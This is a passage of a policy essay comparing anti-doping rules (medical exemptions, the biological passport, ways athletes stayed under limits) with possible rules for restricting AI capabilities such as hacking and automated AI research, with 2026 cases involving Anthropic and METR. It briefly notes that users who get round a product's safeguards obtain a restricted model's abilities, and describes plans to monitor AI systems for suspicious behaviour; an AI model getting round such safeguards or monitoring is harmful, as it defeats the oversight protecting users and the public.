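| | With an exemption | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 181 | 19,958 |
| Medals | 21 | 2,041 |
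| Chance of a medal | 11.6% | 10.2% |

Vernec and Healy adjusted for the size of each country's team and found that athletes with exemptions were 7% more likely to win a medal. The plausible range ran from 31% less likely to 56% more likely, so the study found no clear advantage but couldn't rule out a fairly large one. It also counted only exemptions valid during the Games, so it would have missed a drug that an athlete used to lose weight a month earlier. Vernec and Healy both work for WADA, which oversees the exemption system.

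The small number of exemptions is stronger evidence. Even if all of them had been fraudulent, they would have accounted for only about 1% of the medals. BJSM's *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games*, a follow-up covering 2016 to 2022, found exemptions among 0.9% of Olympic athletes and 2.76% of Paralympic athletes.

Asthma drugs look more suspicious because athletes with asthma won more than their share of medals at the 2002, 2006 and 2010 Winter Olympics. In 2002, they made up 5.2% of competitors and won 15.6% of the medals, Popular Science's *Athletes with asthma tend to do better at the Winter Olympics* reports. But Fitch, in *An overview of asthma and airway hyper-responsiveness in Olympic athletes*, doubts that the drugs explain this. Years of heavy breathing in cold or polluted air can damage the lungs, so the athletes who train hardest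 may be more likely both to develop asthma and to win. Of the 193 athletes approved for inhalers at the 2006 Games, 131 reported no childhood asthma, which fits this explanation.

High doses of some asthma drugs improved sprint power in the trials that Heuberger and Cohen reviewed, so the dose matters. The current list lets athletes inhale limited doses of four of these drugs without an exemption. For salbutamol, the most common of the four, it also limits the concentration in urine. An athlete who exceeds this limit can avoid a violation by proving in a controlled study that a permitted dose caused the result.

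Athletes who need exemptions may also go without them. *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma* reports that some don't apply despite a medical need, and suggests that stigma may be one reason. Vernec and Healy found exemptions in 1.1% of entries from the countries with the largest teams, but only 0.3% of entries from those with the smallest. Athletes in richer countries may find it easier to get a diagnosis and complete the paperwork.

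### Comparing athletes with themselves

When one limit applied to everyone, a man's haemoglobin could rise to 175 grams per litre, whatever his normal level. *Athlete biological passport* (2024) explains that athletes could adjust their doses to stay below such limits, while some clean athletes exceeded them naturally. The Athlete Biological Passport, introduced in 2009, replaced the single limit with a record of each athlete's own values. A computer model predicts a range for each athlete and adjusts it as more samples arrive. Experts then examine unusual results, because altitude or illness might explain them.

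The passport also combines several markers. One of them, the OFF-score, uses haemoglobin and the percentage of red cells that are new:

OFF-score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(percentage of new cells)

Suppose a rider normally has 145 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% of his red cells are new, which gives a score of 145 − 60 × √1 = 85. After a blood transfusion, his haemoglobin rises to 160 and his body makes fewer new cells, so their share falls to 0.49%. His score is now 160 − 60 × √0.49 = 118. He is still well inside the old limits, but the change would stand out in his own record. WADA later added a similar record for steroids, in which a rise in the testosterone ratio from 0.2 to 2 would also stand out.

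Riders told the reform commission that the passport had "transformed the doping landscape", according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report opening the can of worms*. People in the sport had estimated that EPO improved performance by 10–15% in the 1990s. Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping* puts the gain at 3–5% for riders still doping under the passport. These figures are impressions, and Heuberger's EPO trial found a much smaller effect than the riders described. But riders had little reason to exaggerate how well the passport worked, so their agreement that doping had become harder is some evidence that it had.

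Cyclingnews also reports that some riders could use their passport data to judge how much doping would go unnoticed, much as they had used the 50% limit. Small doses of EPO may not change the markers enough to raise suspicion. Transfusions of an athlete's own stored blood are also hard to detect. *Autologous Blood Doping Induced Changes in Red Blood Cell Rheologic Parameters* found that these transfusions improved performance, and cites earlier research in which blood values stayed within an individual's normal variation.

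That variation can be large. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* describes a study of 23 professional cyclists whose haemoglobin concentration fell by 6% during a five-day race. If the model allows for such changes, it will miss some doping, and if it doesn't, the experts will have to examine many innocent riders.

The passport also needs enough samples from each athlete to establish what is normal for them. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* used American test results from 13,646 athletes to develop a score that combines several steroid ratios. The typical unsanctioned athlete had given two samples, and only 3,905 athletes (29%) had given more than three. For the others, the steroid passport must still rely heavily on what is normal for people in general.

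### Did anyone exploit the three criteria?

| Method | What it exploited | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the testosterone ratio normal | A number | Lower limit, isotope tests, personal records |
| Taking EPO up to 50% haematocrit | A number | A urine test for EPO, then the passport |
| Probenecid in 1988 | A missing name | One list for all sports |
| THG | A substance missing from laboratory tests | A new test and broader clauses on similar drugs |
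| Backdated prescription | An exception | Independent doctors now review applications |

None of these methods relied on a drug that failed two of WADA's three criteria. Designing such a drug would have had little point, because WADA applies the criteria before anyone is accused and athletes can't appeal its decision to list a substance.

The criteria could matter more for an unlisted drug, as the Calle Williams case showed. A new steroid would meet two of them even without any evidence about performance, because an untested drug is a potential health risk and secretly taking one to win almost certainly violates the spirit of sport. Its maker could in theory have argued that it met only one, but the case would have been weak. If the rule had required a drug to meet every criterion, with proof of a benefit, the lack of studies on THG could have kept it legal.

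This is an advantage of requiring only two criteria, but it doesn't show that any two-of-three rule would be hard to game. WADA's criteria are easy to meet, and WADA decides whether a substance meets them. If the criteria had been precise, with published cut-offs, drug makers could have aimed below them, as cyclists did with the 50% limit. In most of the known cases, a test, a witness or a confession exposed the athlete, so these cases can't show how many other methods worked.

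## What would each kind of test do with real AI capabilities?

A two-of-three rule would probably restrict AI models that can exploit software flaws or help make biological weapons, but not models that are only very persuasive. For models that speed up AI research, the result depends on whether the regulator counts indirect harm. Two cases from 2026, both involving Anthropic, suggest that getting reliable evidence may be harder than choosing the rule.

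### Four capabilities under four tests

The counting rules need criteria to count. The three below are an illustration invented for this comparison, although each resembles a criterion that OpenAI or Meta has used:

- Severe harm: the capability could plausibly lead to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- Real added ability: people can do significantly more with the model than with the tools and AI models of 2023.
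- Hard to reverse: a year after the incident, people would still be unable to undo most of the harm.

| | Exploiting software flaws | Speeding up AI research | Helping to make biological weapons | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Yes | If indirect harm counts | Yes | Not shown |
| Real added ability | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| Hard to reverse | Mostly no | If indirect harm counts | Yes | Mostly no |
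| **Compute line (10<sup>26</sup>)** | Only models above it | Only models above it | Only models above it | Only models above it |
| **One-trait rule** | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Probably restricted |
| **Two-of-three rule** | Restricted | If indirect harm counts | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| **All-criteria rule** | Not restricted | If indirect harm counts | Only if added ability is proven | Not restricted |

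The compute line gives the same answer for all four capabilities, because it doesn't measure any of them.

Exploiting software flaws probably fails the third criterion, because owners can usually repair their software and restore their data, although they cannot undo the theft of a secret. OpenAI found that cybersecurity meets all five of its criteria, but immediate harm also satisfies the last of them. Adding one word to a criterion can therefore determine whether a rule that requires every criterion covers hacking.

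A model that speeds up AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly. The fear is that faster research will produce systems that nobody can control. If the regulator counts only direct harm, the capability meets just one criterion, so the two-of-three rule doesn't restrict it. Anthropic does count indirect harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly.

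With biological weapons, the dispute is about how much the models add. Anthropic distinguishes between helping people with basic training, such as a science degree, to make known weapons, and helping a well-funded team to develop new ones. The second would normally require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The research group Active Site tested something close to the first kind of help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the study, 153 beginners were randomly assigned to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance, and today's models are much stronger than the ones tested.

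Under an all-criteria rule, a regulator would have to wait for better trials. The two-of-three rule restricts the capability whatever the trials find, which is useful when the evidence comes late. But two of the criteria, severity and irreversibility, describe biological weapons rather than the model, so a weak chatbot that can only recite a biology textbook might qualify too. A regulator could fix this by requiring real added ability and either severity or irreversibility, much as WADA proposed making performance compulsory in 2012, but the decision would then depend on the disputed trials again.

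*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive. A month later, roughly 40% of the change in people's views remained. Nobody has shown that such shifts could kill people or cost billions. A critic could argue that an election result stands even if voters later change their minds back, and an official who agreed might find two criteria met.

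### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for programming at the time, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to roughly 50 organizations under its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for securing important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The organizations searched their own code for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations.

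Anthropic justified the restriction by describing a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. That looks like an overall judgement, since the company cited a general improvement rather than a score the model had passed.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

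The research group Epoch AI published the fullest public check, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It treated finding a flaw and building an attack on it as separate skills, and measured the second by combining about 15 sets of test tasks. On that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

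The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

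The result depends on the baseline. Mythos Preview adds a lot at both skills compared with the AI of 2023, but compared with the models of early 2026, it clearly adds something only at building attacks. A regulator using the later baseline might restrict that skill and permit the other, although both come in the same model.

AISLE's finding is also a problem for compute thresholds, since small open models fall far below them. Recognizing a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, but an attacker can split the code among many cheap copies of a small model.

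Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June, while vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). When a user asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, another model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*).

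Any test applied to the underlying model gives the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they have the same training compute and the same skills. A ban on the capacity to hack would therefore cover both. A test of what customers can get out of each product could permit Fable 5 and restrict Mythos 5, but only while Fable 5's safeguards work, because a user who gets round them has something close to Mythos 5.

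### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in either of two ways, like a one-trait rule. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions of its own:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
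- It must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9<sup>2</sup> = 81. If compute still only triples in the faster year, efficiency has to improve 81 / 3 = 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3<sup>3</sup>) in one.

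Cotra (2026) extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think, so speeding up only their own work has a limited effect. If both matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast without extra computers takes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times as much work from researchers. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, because each discovery is harder to find than the last, but calls the figure very uncertain.

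The same laboratory could therefore correctly report all of the following: AI has made its progress twice as fast, its discoveries three times as fast and its researchers nine times as fast. Code output is another measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. The American bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" could refer to any of these figures.

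### METR's estimate

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate of the overall rate. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

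The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who watched only compute would have had no warning of the acceleration.

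METR acknowledged that the acceleration it estimated might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that progress on "messy" work might be slower, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It also acknowledged that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look bigger. Readers can't judge these possibilities well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

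Researchers disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In August the company had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed". By November, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought that Anthropic had crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a more exact threshold would not have settled the disagreement.

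Anthropic didn't have to settle it, because its policy also counts expected acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the research is heading, while the earlier assessment was about a single model.

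Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. WADA uses the word "potential" for a similar reason. But outsiders can't check a forecast the company keeps private. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date.

The consequences are mild enough that a forecast may be enough evidence. Anthropic doesn't have to stop development. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company won't promise to follow them alone. If the forecast is wrong, Anthropic will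 have done some extra security work, but the same forecast would be weak evidence for sending someone to prison under the American bill.

### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

WADA can ban one steroid without affecting any other drug, but AI capabilities are linked. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its broader skill with software, so a rule that removed its hacking ability might also remove much of its programming ability.

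A model can also change while keeping the same name, whereas a drug is the same substance in every laboratory. The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. According to Epoch AI, some people who argued that the two companies' models were about equal were thinking of the early version. Results also vary with the tools and computing time a model is given.

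AI also lacks a good equivalent of a dose. WADA can let athletes take enough pseudoephedrine for a cold and ban larger amounts. The closest equivalent in AI is how much computation someone uses on a task, but a bank checking all its software for flaws may use far more than a thief who needs only one.

Restricting a model also harms the people it could protect. If a hospital can't use a hacking model, it is left with security flaws that the model would have found, and attackers may find them first with other tools. By contrast, an athlete who gives up a banned drug they don't medically need mainly loses an advantage over rivals.

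The yearly cycle is too slow for AI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and put a model of the same class on general release 63 days later, at less than half the price. On WADA's normal timetable, a substance that first became known in early April would only just be in time for that year's draft list, and a ban would start the following January. Anti-doping officials can also correct some misses years later by retesting a stored sample and taking back a medal, whereas nobody can recall a published model.

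Finally, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. Anti-doping officials can collect an athlete's urine without warning, and the athlete can't edit the laboratory's report. METR saw Anthropic's data at the company's invitation, and the company decided what METR could publish. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It also promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. This would help, but the offer is voluntary and a company can withdraw it.

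### Features that could transfer, and what they would cost

**A monitoring stage** would transfer well to AI. A regulator could require developers to report test results for a worrying capability before it decides whether to restrict that capability. Anthropic makes a similar suggestion for AI research, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger milder precautions. The drawback is that monitoring delays restrictions. WADA monitored tramadol for 12 years before its ban took effect, and a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights in much less time. A monitoring stage for AI would therefore need a deadline, after which the regulator had to restrict the capability, stop monitoring it or explain publicly why it needed more time. Unlike WADA's programme, it should measure what models can do as well as how many people use them.

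**A fixed calendar** makes an authority review the whole list even when nobody is complaining. A yearly review is too infrequent for AI, where policies can change quickly. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. A review every three months, with emergency powers in between, would work better. More frequent reviews would require more staff and give developers less time to adapt to each change. A company that knew the dates could also release a model just before a decision, so the rules would have to cover models already released.

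**Exemptions for vetted users** already exist in AI. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, with fewer blocks for security professionals who qualify. Like WADA's exemptions for medical need, this reduces the harm that a restriction does to legitimate users, in this case defenders. The drawbacks include background checks and the risk that a thief steals an approved account or an approved employee turns to crime. Exemptions may also favour organizations that can handle the paperwork. Athletes from the largest Olympic teams had medical exemptions more often than those from the smallest, and an unpaid programmer who maintains widely used software could be at a similar disadvantage. If access depended on a law, AI applicants would also need a right to appeal a refusal, as athletes have.

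**Catch-all clauses** would stop a developer from escaping a restriction by renaming or slightly changing a model. WADA accepts similarity in either structure or effect. Effect is the better test for AI, because a distilled model can have a different design from its teacher and still do the same things. A clause could cover any model that performs about as well as a listed one on specified hacking tasks. But developers wouldn't always know in advance whether the clause applied to them. If Mythos Preview had been listed, GPT-5.5 might have counted as similar on the tests available in April but as clearly weaker on the harder tests that followed. This uncertainty makes a catch-all clause much better suited to a duty to notify the regulator than to a criminal ban.

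WADA mostly fails to **publish its reasons**, and an AI regulator should do better. It could name the criteria each capability met and summarize the evidence, but publishing full details could help attackers or let rival companies copy a training method. METR dealt with this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see the full report. Giving a regulator the complete evidence and the public a shortened version would protect most secrets, but the public would have to trust the regulator on the rest.

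Athletes have no **right of review** for the list itself, although the Calle Williams ruling gave them one for drugs banned only as similar to listed ones. In AI, outside review has already exposed weak reasoning. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR found that the August report understated the acceleration. Neither review was legally binding.

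People who think a regulator has missed a danger should have a legal right of review, and so should companies that think it has raised a false alarm. The main drawback is delay. If a restriction is suspended during the review, a dangerous model may spread, and if it stays in force, a harmless model may be obsolete before its developer wins. At the Olympics, panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport aim to decide urgent cases within 24 hours. A dispute like the one over Anthropic's research would take far longer, since METR needed 11 weeks inside the company to produce an estimate it still considered highly uncertain.
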